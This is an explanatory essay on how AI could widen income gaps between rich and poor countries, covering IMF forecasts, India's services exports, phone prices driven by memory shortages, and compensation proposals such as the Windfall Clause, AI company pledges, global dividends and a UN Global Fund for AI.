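A country can gain from AI and still fall further behind. If AI raises incomes by 5% in a country where people earn $80,000 a year and by 3% in one where they earn $1,000, people in the richer country gain $4,000 each and people in the poorer one gain $30. The gap grows, but neither country has suffered a loss that would call for compensation.

A loss of that kind can be hard to see. Suppose Talava, the imaginary country in the examples, would have grown by 4% a year without AI and grows by 3% with it. Talavans get richer every year, yet after a decade they are about 9% poorer than they would have been. Such a slowdown would matter a great deal to poor countries. On average, they have been catching up with rich ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank that lists AI among the threats to this trend.

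### The argument that whole countries could lose

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) sets out the argument that later studies build on. Poor countries mostly have labour and natural resources to sell, and AI may let companies produce the same goods with less of both. These countries would then get lower prices for their exports and could buy fewer imports with what they earn, which economists call a worsening of the terms of trade.

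In one model of a resource exporter, rich countries combine skilled labour with imported resources, and the exporter receives a fixed share of world output. Suppose world output is $100 and the exporter's share is 10%, or $10. If AI raises output to $120 but cuts the share to 7%, the exporter gets $8.40, which is 16% less than before, even though world output has grown by 20%. With a 7% share, world output would have to grow by 43% for the exporter to break even.

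Wages fall if companies want less labour at the old wage once they have the new technology. A government can tax the winners to compensate the losers, but not if the winners live abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that entire nations could end up worse off. They expect some developing countries to win, and mention China, whose economy now depends less on cheap labour.

It is uncertain whether resource prices will fall. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce overall demand for energy and materials, though they noted that data centres use a lot of electricity. Developing countries also produce several of the minerals that the AI industry needs, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). A copper exporter might benefit from AI for years before any fall in demand for materials hurt it.

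### What the forecasts find

The most detailed global forecast is *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). To estimate how much AI would raise productivity in each region, they multiplied the share of jobs that AI could affect by an index of the region's preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and adjusted for access to the technology. They then entered these estimates into the IMF's model of the world economy, with a cautious and an optimistic assumption about AI's overall effect.

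| Region | GDP gain after ten years, cautious | GDP gain after ten years, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

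Every region gains in Cerutti and colleagues' model, largely because of their method. They calculate productivity gains by multiplying positive numbers, so AI raises productivity everywhere. The model also leaves out unemployment, so it cannot show what happens to a country whose displaced workers find no other job. Even when the researchers halve the productivity gain in poorer countries to represent export restrictions on AI technology, those countries still gain, but the gap widens. The study is therefore weak evidence that no country will lose, although it is good evidence that the gains will be uneven.

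One reason to doubt Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is that much of AI's benefit in rich countries comes in services such as health care and education, which are mostly sold at home. If AI makes these services cheaper, the dollar and other rich countries' currencies could fall against those of poorer countries, whose people could then afford more imports.

Forecasts of AI's effect on output vary widely. UNDP's *Why AI may widen inequality between countries* (2025), a presentation on Asia and the Pacific, suggests that AI could add 2% or more to annual GDP growth. Over ten years, that would make output more than 20% larger, compared with the 3% that Cerutti and colleagues expect for emerging Asia in their optimistic case. UNDP's main concern is also a widening gap. Its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that countries start from such different positions that AI could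 reverse a long period of narrowing inequality between them.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) collects forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output grows tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel considers the distribution of the gains the core unresolved question, and notes that most of the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply to the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

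The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced workers much more in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. One reason is that AI can affect a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries. Cerutti and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 26% in low-income countries. A country of small farmers has little to gain or lose from AI in the near term. The countries most at risk are probably those in between, where many people now do office work for foreign customers.

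### Exported services: the case of India

India is the largest of these. Its technology companies write software, answer calls and process paperwork for clients worldwide. The table combines the industry association Nasscom's estimates of net hiring with the Indian government's figures for all services exports.

| Year to March | Net new technology jobs | Services exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 450,000 | $255 billion |
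| 2023 | 290,000 | $325 billion |
| 2024 | 60,000 | $341 billion |
| 2025 | 126,000 | $388 billion |

India's exports rose by about half in three years, so the country as a whole had not lost its foreign customers by early 2025. The collapse in hiring in the first full financial year after ChatGPT's release is more worrying. But Indian companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and their American clients cut technology budgets when interest rates rose. The chatbots of 2023 could help a programmer but not take over a project. AI may have contributed to the collapse, but it was probably not the main cause.

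These figures end before AI agents could reliably finish a day's programming on their own. They also cover tourism, consulting and the Indian offices of foreign banks, so they could hide a decline in call centres. The World Bank reports that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia by reshaping global supply chains, especially in firms with foreign connections.

Call centres appear vulnerable on cost. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) estimates that a human agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including managers, offices and idle time, while a professionally run voice AI costs 4 to 9 rupees. The estimates come partly from companies that sell voice AI, which have an interest in making it look cheap. Even with these estimates, the ranges overlap slightly, so the cheapest Indian call centres may survive for a while by competing on price.

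AI could increase or reduce the programming work that companies send abroad. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that coding tools may make it easier to work with engineers abroad, which would make their lower wages more attractive. But companies tend to send abroad the work that is easiest to specify in writing, which may also be the easiest to automate.

### Factories returning to rich countries

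If robots replace cheap labour, companies may no longer need to manufacture in poor countries. Cerutti and colleagues cite 2022 research that found advances in robotics could reduce GDP in developing countries, especially if robots replaced unskilled workers.

There is little sign so far that automation is moving factories back to rich countries. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in the 2010s, but announced in 2019 that it would close them and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Factories in developing countries can buy the same machines, and Hyundai's plant near Chennai already uses AI to inspect car bodies. A factory also needs suppliers, ports and growing markets nearby, and many of those are now in Asia.

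The greater danger is to countries that have not industrialised yet. If clothing factories need only a tenth as many workers, Ethiopia may never get the jobs that Bangladesh got. That would be a loss compared with a world without AI, but nobody could identify the workers who would have had those jobs.

### Profits and taxes that go abroad

A country can also lose money through AI it chooses to buy. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which local firms replace workers with AI agents from foreign suppliers. An accounting firm in Talava that does this still serves Talavan customers, but part of what those customers pay now leaves the country, and Talava must export something to pay for the agents.

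Suppose Talavans spend 40% of their income on goods that countries trade, 30% on local services that AI can help produce, and 30% on personal services such as haircuts. Talava produces $16 billion of tradable goods, which supports a total income of $40 billion ($16 billion ÷ 0.40). Local service firms then start paying 10% of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers. Total income falls to $37.2 billion ($16 billion ÷ 0.43). Of the $2.8 billion loss, $1.1 billion goes to the suppliers. The other $1.7 billion is lost because displaced workers have less to spend on haircuts and other goods and services.

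This result depends on wages being unable to fall further, so that people who lose their jobs stay out of work. If wages could fall, more of these people would find jobs elsewhere. Services also become cheaper, so consumption may rise even as income falls.

Levy Yeyati uses Brazil's national accounts from before generative AI to calculate when further adoption of AI agents reduces the country's output. In local services, output falls unless the agents cost less than about 15% of the human work they replace. For exporters, the threshold is about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad. Professionally run voice AI in India costs roughly half as much as human agents, far above the 15% threshold, though some of that money pays for Indian phone lines and staff. Competition between AI suppliers could therefore matter more to a poor country than how capable the technology is.

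Governments would lose tax revenue too. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an account of an IMF workshop, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues expect automation to erode taxes on wages just as governments need to spend more on people out of work. If a Talavan firm replaces a clerk who earns $10,000 with an AI service that costs $6,000, it makes $4,000 more profit. At a 15% tax on wages and 25% on profits, the government loses $1,500 in wage tax and gains $1,000 in profit tax from the firm, while the foreign supplier may pay it nothing.

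### Memory chips and the price of a phone

AI companies also compete with other buyers for supplies such as memory chips, which both data centres and phones need. New chip factories take years to build, so when AI companies outbid phone makers, phones become more expensive, even for people who have never used AI.

In December 2026 the market research firm IDC forecast that shipments of phones priced under $200 would fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, reducing their share of the market from 42% to 19%. According to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese report on the forecast, the main reason is a shortage of memory, and AI orders and multi-year supply agreements together take up about half of the available capacity.

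Some of the missing 353 million phones will still be sold, but at a higher price. A phone that goes from $180 to $210, for example, leaves the under-$200 category but stays on the market. IDC expects the whole market to shrink by about 314 million phones, which means that sales above $200 would rise by about 39 million. If sales above $200 would have fallen by a tenth without these repriced phones, about 112 million of the missing phones will have moved up in price and about 241 million will not be sold at all.

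AI is probably responsible for most of the lost sales, since nothing else has changed the memory market on this scale. It is not responsible for all of them, because memory prices rose and fell sharply long before the AI boom and people were already keeping their phones for longer. The figure of half the capacity also does not measure AI's share of the shortage, since some of the supply agreements may be for other products, and a small increase in demand can raise prices a great deal when factories cannot make more chips.

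The forecast is also uncertain. IDC has cut its 2027 forecast for phones under $200 by about 105 million, from 285 million (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). But it has become more optimistic about smartphone shipments in 2026, and now predicts a 14% fall instead of the 16.7% it forecast in August (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, expects shipments in 2027 to be 81% of their 2025 level (GeekRadar, *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025*, 2026), while IDC's figures imply 75%.

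The rise in average phone prices exaggerates what buyers lose. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, about 50% more than in 2025. But the average rises whenever cheap phones disappear, even if no phone changes price. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the change in what people buy would by itself lift the average from $455 to $585, more than half of the increase. Manufacturers are likely to raise prices by 10% to 30%, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

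Suppose Talavans used to buy 2 million cheap phones a year at $100, and now buy 1.4 million at $125. Those who still buy lose $35 million a year. Those who stop buying lose up to $25 each, depending on how much more than $100 they would have paid, which adds about $7.5 million and brings the total to $42.5 million. If the price would have risen to $105 without AI, about $33 million of the total loss is due to AI. If it would have risen to $115, AI's share is only about $15 million.

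The losers include people in frontier states. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan K, 2026) lists India and China as markets that the memory shortage will hit. Much of the extra money goes to memory makers in South Korea and the United States, so a levy on AI developers alone would miss some of the companies that profited most. The loss may be temporary, because IDC expects supply to improve in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

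AI companies also need large amounts of capital. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that if investors come to expect very fast growth from AI, interest rates could rise before the growth arrives. If Talava's government owed $24 billion, 60% of the country's yearly output, an extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it $240 million a year. That is two-thirds of what Talava would gain from AI after ten years if it matched the low-income countries in the cautious IMF forecast. The workshop found little evidence that markets already expected such growth.

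### Proving that AI caused a loss

Official statistics will show a very large loss but not a small one. Suppose Talava's services exports normally vary by about 10% from year to year, and AI permanently lowers them by 5%. Even with a perfect estimate of what exports would otherwise have been, it would take about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure that the fall was more than chance. A 40% fall, like the one Talava suffered, would be obvious within a year, but its cause might not be, because the clients could have left over a recession, a better offer from Vietnam or a new American tax.

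Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. The United Nations panel warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, and considers it particularly serious in layoff announcements. A manager would rather tell investors that AI has made workers unnecessary than admit to hiring too many. If compensation depended on whether AI caused the job losses, AI companies would have the opposite incentive and would blame other causes, such as a recession.

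Research has not settled whether AI is reducing employment or wages. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to that of other workers. Studies of Danish data find almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. Both findings could be right, because the countries have different labour markets and the studies measure different things. Comparing exposed and unexposed workers also cannot show a country's total loss, because people who lose exposed jobs may move into other occupations and push down wages there.

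A scheme could pay countries according to how exposed their jobs are to AI, without having to establish what caused their losses. But the World Bank notes that exposure is not the same as use, and that exposure indexes rely on fixed descriptions of what each occupation does. A highly exposed job can also become more productive and better paid, so the scheme would pay some countries that gain from AI.

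Requiring strict proof can leave almost everyone without compensation. In 1962 the United States set up a programme for workers displaced by imports, who had to show that tariff cuts were the major cause of their loss. The government approved no group of workers until 1969, and Congress relaxed the test in 1974. A Talavan clerk would find it harder to prove what caused their loss, because the evidence would be held by an insurer in Germany and an AI company in California. People who were never hired would have no case. The UN panel wants AI developers to give national statistical offices more data, which would help show where companies use AI but not what would have happened without it.

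Another approach is to compensate countries for a measured fall in export earnings, whatever its cause. From 1975 to 2000, a European scheme called Stabex paid countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific when their earnings from a listed export, such as coffee or groundnuts, fell well below the average of recent years. An AI version could set a threshold for Talava's services exports at $1.7 billion, which is 15% below their recent average of $2 billion, and pay half of any shortfall below it. If exports fell to $1.2 billion, the shortfall would be $500 million and the payment $250 million.

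Such a scheme could pay within a year, without a trial. It would not compensate people who paid more for a phone, and it would pay just as much if an earthquake or bad government had driven the clients away. AI companies could reasonably object to covering those losses, so at least part of the money would have to come from someone who had agreed to insure Talava.

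## Would companies pay? The Windfall Clause and its successors

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become a large share of the world's economic output. The company would sign before anyone knows whether it will earn that much, and would owe little or nothing until it does.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter version of the proposal, proposes putting the promise in force before any one company has a serious prospect of such profits. People agree more easily to share a lottery prize before the draw than after it. Similarly, directors who would never give away $250 billion might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of owing it decades from now.

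### What a company would owe

The payment depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. O'Keefe and colleagues divide the profit into brackets, as an income tax does, and the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. They stress that their rates are only an illustration. The table applies the rates to two invented profits, using the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion for world output in 2026 (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

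| Profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Rate | Owed on a profit of $300 billion | Owed on a profit of $2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | first $126 billion | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | $1.7 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | – | $247.4 billion |
| Above 10% | over $12.6 trillion | 50% | – | – |
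| Total | | | $1.7 billion (0.6% of profit) | $258.8 billion (10.4% of profit) |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company keeps at least half of any extra dollar of profit, before tax. The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. It is meant to start payments while they are small, because a company that has paid for several years would struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

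Splitting the $258.8 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $31. Talava, the imaginary country of 20 million people, would get about $620 million a year, which is within the range of its estimated losses from AI. The smaller payment would give Talava only about $4 million.

In 2020 only one company in the world, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, earned enough to owe anything. Some technology companies have since passed the first threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $160 billion before tax in 2025 and would have owed roughly $400 million. Full-year results for 2026 are not out yet, but Alphabet would need about eight times its 2025 profit to reach the 20% bracket. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably owe nothing. In August 2026 both still appeared to have struggled to turn a profit, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign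 wealth fund?*

The sum owed under the brackets also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. If one company made profits equal to 9% of world output, it would owe about $2 trillion a year. If ten companies made 0.9% each, they would owe about $100 billion between them, a twentieth as much on the same total profit. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a world in which one or two companies dominate. Competition should lower prices, which helps customers everywhere, but a Talavan clerk who lost her job to AI would be no better protected with ten companies in the market than with one.

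### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing the clause to improve a company's reputation with customers and especially with AI researchers, some of whom prefer to work for a responsible employer. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. The company would benefit from the day it signed, long before it owed much.

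A company might also promise to share its profits to protect itself politically. If it earned 2% of world output while millions of people lost their jobs, it would be an obvious target for punitive taxes or nationalisation. Other governments would have a reason to object to a seizure if their citizens were due a share of the profits. A mining company in the Belgian Congo provides a loose precedent. It made so much from uranium for the first atomic bombs that it feared criticism and nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

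The main argument, however, is that the promise costs little as long as huge profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the payments have a total present value of about $650 million in 2010 dollars. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

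This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $170 billion today. Investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic at over $1 trillion each, so they presumably see a fair chance of very large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall began to look likely, and no leading AI company is known to have signed.

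A promise can be nearly free for the company and still valuable to the world, partly because shareholders may discount future money more steeply than governments do. At 10% a year, shareholders value a dollar due in 41 years at about 2 cents. A government that discounted at 2% would value it at about 44 cents. Both sides can therefore gain, but only if the payment is a long way off, which is little help to people who lose their income in the next few years.

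### Whether the law allows it

The directors of an American company must act in its interests, and giving away a tenth of its profits might seem to breach that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there rarely second-guess business decisions, but they require charitable gifts to be reasonable and use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on the size of a gift, the court approved a museum donation that shareholders valued at up to 17% of the company's net income.

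A payment under the clause could be far larger in dollars than any of these gifts, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but nobody could know in 2005 what the options would be worth.

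The comparison is persuasive for a company that signs early. By the same reasoning, a company that signed when a windfall was already likely would be making a much more expensive gift, and its shareholders would have a stronger case if they sued. They would normally have three years from the signing to do so. Chinese law encourages companies to give to charity, which is promising, but O'Keefe and colleagues are not experts on it and call their reading preliminary.

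### Who could enforce it

The company would sign the contract with a distributor, an organisation set up to receive and spend the money. If the company refused to pay, the distributor could sue. American courts often enforce a promise to a charity even when the charity gave nothing in return, particularly if the charity has relied on the promise, for example by hiring staff.

Talava's government would not be a party to the agreement, so whether Talavans got anything would depend on the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three versions of the distributor. A fund run by experts could pay for whatever projects did the most good, with managers from several countries who could not approve grants that mainly helped their own. A trust could make every living person an equal beneficiary, with the right to take its managers to court. The third version would have teams of specialists use AI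 to work on the UN's development goals. Only the trust would give a Talavan clerk a legal claim of her own, but her claim would be against the trust, which would have to sue the company.

In a dispute over hundreds of billions of dollars, the distributor would also face one of the most powerful organisations in the world, which might have the best AI lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that could help the company win the case. They think these measures could also reduce the risk that the company would bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, but admit that the rule of law depends on much more than one contract.

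### Ways out

A company could try to avoid paying by booking its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed. The contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of everything it owns. Selling the AI business to an outsider would not avoid payment either, because the sale price would count as profit. The company also could not lawfully pay shareholders money it already owed to the distributor.

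Other loopholes are harder to close. Yelizarova points out that companies can hide profits, reinvest them or put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. An AI company that spends everything it earns on data centres can become very valuable without ever reporting a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payment on market value, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders, but then a company might owe billions in a year when it made a loss. Key people can also leave to start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, and a promise made by their old employer would not bind the new company.

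The two parties could also renegotiate. A distributor facing ten years of litigation might accept a tenth of the money now. The distributor's founding documents could forbid such a deal, or could let an outside group sue managers who accept too little.

A private agreement cannot stop the American government from taxing windfall profits or nationalising the company before the money is paid out. If the government taxed the highest profits at 60% and did not let the company deduct a 50% payment under the clause, the company would lose money on every extra dollar it earned. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that an appropriate tax should replace the payment, and that an independent body should decide which taxes qualify. They would not want a poorly designed national tax to displace a working global scheme. But the American government could ignore that body's ruling, and a tax that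 paid for American pensions would leave Talava with nothing.

### A model of the race between companies

Some researchers think the clause could also make AI safer, since companies have less reason to cut corners on safety if the winner of a race must share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this idea by adding a pledge to an existing mathematical model of an AI race.

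Each company in the model chooses how careful to be, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Care slows a company down, and the fastest company wins. If its system then causes a disaster, everyone gets nothing. Enmity measures how much the companies dislike losing to a rival, from 0 (a rival's victory is as good as their own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster). When the companies know one another's strength, the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

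A pledge makes losing less painful, because part of the winner's profit goes to causes that the losers also value to some extent. If *t* is the share pledged and *d* is how much companies dislike giving to those causes (0 means as good as keeping the money, 1 as bad as a disaster), the pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t* × *d*)

With *d* at 0.2, the example gives these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster |
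|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 56% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 28% |
| 65% | 0.20 | under 1% |

Bova and colleagues find that companies often do better with a large pledge than with none, because a smaller prize that survives is worth more than a larger one that a disaster will probably destroy. They are more willing to pledge when the race is more dangerous. In a typical race between two companies, both would gain by pledging the entire prize if *d* was at most 0.4. Companies that learn their rivals' strength after signing seldom want to cancel the pledge, although the leader would like to weaken it.

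These results are encouraging, but they depend on pledges much larger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate. Their brackets take about 10% of a profit equal to 2% of world output, and in the example a 10% pledge hardly reduces the risk. A *d* of 0.4 means a company values a dollar given away at 60 cents. That may be true of some founders, but a pension fund that owns shares is unlikely to value donations that highly. If the owners put no value on the donations, *d* is 1 and the pledge has no effect on safety.

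Companies would be more willing to sign if they could choose causes they liked, but those might not include compensating Talavan clerks. The model also rests on the assumptions that the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, that there is a single winner, and that the winner pays. In the real race, American and Chinese companies would all have to sign. A company far enough ahead to be completely safe and still win would be better off without the pledge, and it would also be the hardest to force to pay.

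### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI, which helped to fund the research behind the Windfall Clause, once capped its investors' profits. From 2019, its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the company. At the end of 2025 it held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If OpenAI's profits are large but not enormous, a fixed stake gives the foundation more than the cap would have. If profits become enormous, which is the case the cap was designed for, the stake probably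 gives it less, because investors now keep what would have gone to the nonprofit above the cap.

The change also shows how a company can lawfully get out of a promise. OpenAI negotiated with its investors and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Its mission was to benefit all of humanity, but nobody outside the United States had a right to object.

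The OpenAI Foundation still describes its mission in those words, and its first programmes include curing diseases and reducing the risks of AI. People in poor countries could benefit greatly from a new medicine if they can get it. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. It then approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on The New York Times. That $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets. Almost all of its wealth is in shares of one company, and it would have to sell some of them to give much more.

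At Anthropic the promises are mostly personal. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make these pledges easier to carry out, because the shares now have a public price and buyers. If the co-founders together owned 10% of a company worth $1.2 trillion, 80% of that stake would be worth $96 billion. The Windfall Clause would currently yield nothing from Anthropic.

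But the donors choose who receives the money, and they may prefer AI safety research or American charities to a fund for Talava. The investors who bought shares in November made no such pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, and the directors owe no duty to the people that purpose is meant to help. Neither company is known to have made a promise that people in other countries could enforce.

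Without waiting for a windfall, a company could give 1% of its shares to an independent trust whose founding documents named people in poorer countries as the beneficiaries. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, that would be worth about $24 billion. Google made a similar promise when it went public in 2004, pledging about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy. A gift of shares is harder to evade than a pledge of future profits, because the company has already handed the shares over and the trust benefits from any growth in the company's value, whether or not the company reports a profit.

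### Public stakes that pay citizens

In 2026 several American proposals would have given a share of AI companies to the public, but only to Americans. OpenAI's April paper on industrial policy proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a stake in the growth from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies and pay the proceeds to Americans. President Trump also seemed interested. Zuckerman reports that he promised in June that "the public will become very rich". His government had already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining and quantum computing companies.

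Economists on the left and right object that the American government, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to buy shares. Sanders's plan would avoid this by taking the shares as a levy, though the companies might challenge that in court. Zuckerman worries that a fund would mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that needs AI shares to rise has less reason to regulate the companies strictly or to help foreign rivals, so such a fund could be worse for Talava than no fund.

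These funds are limited to Americans partly because sharing the money worldwide would leave each American with much less. A half stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $1.2 trillion. If a fund paid out 4% of that each year, each American would get about $145. Split among everyone in the world, the same money would come to about $6 a person, and American politicians would have to justify the $139 difference to voters.

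Other countries can get a stake by buying one. Norway's oil fund holds over $2 trillion, invested in thousands of companies around the world. Talava's government could buy shares in listed AI companies as a kind of insurance, since they would probably rise if AI took over more of the work that Talavans do for foreign clients. But Talava would have to pay the full market price, which Norway could afford because it had oil to sell, and Talava would lose money if the AI boom collapsed.

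### A dividend for everyone

Yelizarova's organisation, the Windfall Trust, is separate from the trust that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch. She proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from a fund that would hold AI wealth for all of humanity. People of any nationality would have a legal claim to the money. Most people in the 2026 survey on AI wealth also preferred cash to government spending.

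Yelizarova contrasts two existing dividends. Alaska pays each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 a year out of its oil revenue, but the residents do not own the fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects their entitlement, and children's shares stay in trust until adulthood. Yelizarova prefers durable claims like those of the Cherokee members.

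She also describes how such claims can fail. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply, and a few buyers became extremely rich. A Talavan who could sell a lifetime of AI dividends for $50 might well do so in a bad year. The fund could prevent this by making the claims impossible to sell.

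Finding the money is the harder problem. Alaska and the Cherokee nation each control the source of their revenue, but a global fund would have no money until someone paid into it. The fund would need about $830 billion a year to give everyone on earth $100 annually. A single company would have to make about $5.4 trillion in yearly profit to owe that much under the illustrative Windfall Clause, more than 30 times Alphabet's 2025 profit. Yelizarova also considers acquiring shares early or taxing AI profits, and suggests that a crisis may make governments more willing to act, as the Depression and the Second World War did before they founded the IMF and the World Bank.

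AI companies have so far paid for some of the planning. In August 2026 OpenAI awarded $1 million in grants to 14 projects (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). One grant went to the Windfall Trust, for working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU and Latin America, and for an international group on preparing for AI's economic effects. None of the regional groups covers Africa or Asia, where most recipients of a global dividend would live.

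## Would governments pay? A global AI fund and the record of climate finance

Governments can tax, so they don't have to wait for AI companies to volunteer money for other countries. The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund for AI that would take contributions from governments, charities and companies, but by early December 2026 no government appeared to have pledged anything to it. Rich countries have promised climate finance since the 1990s to help poorer ones cut emissions and cope with warming, and what they have paid is probably the best guide to what they would pay into an AI fund.

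### The Global Fund for AI

In September 2024 a group of experts advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". They wanted every country to have enough skills, compute and data to adapt existing models and take part in international work on AI. Guterres set out a plan in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025), which sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

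| Tier | What a country typically has | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no AI strategy | Aid, charity, its own taxes |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Some computing power in universities or ministries, first trials in health or farming | Mostly the same |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or cluster, some start-ups | Charities, development banks and private partners together |
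| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use, stable power, a skilled workforce | The same, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own large models and advanced research | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would mainly serve tier 0 countries and some in tier 1, where private investors expect too little return. Guterres estimates that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would steer the fund, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would close once it met its goals.

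Some grants would depend on results. Guterres's model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and releases money as countries reach agreed targets. Good targets may be harder to find for AI, since a country could install all the chips it had promised without any clinic using them. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in November 2026 that computing power and training numbers are only partial measures.

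Guterres also wants a global fund because other schemes leave gaps. He calculated in 2025 that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the AI funds announced by then, several of which had no clear source of money. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have since begun to carry out a separate funding plan in five countries.

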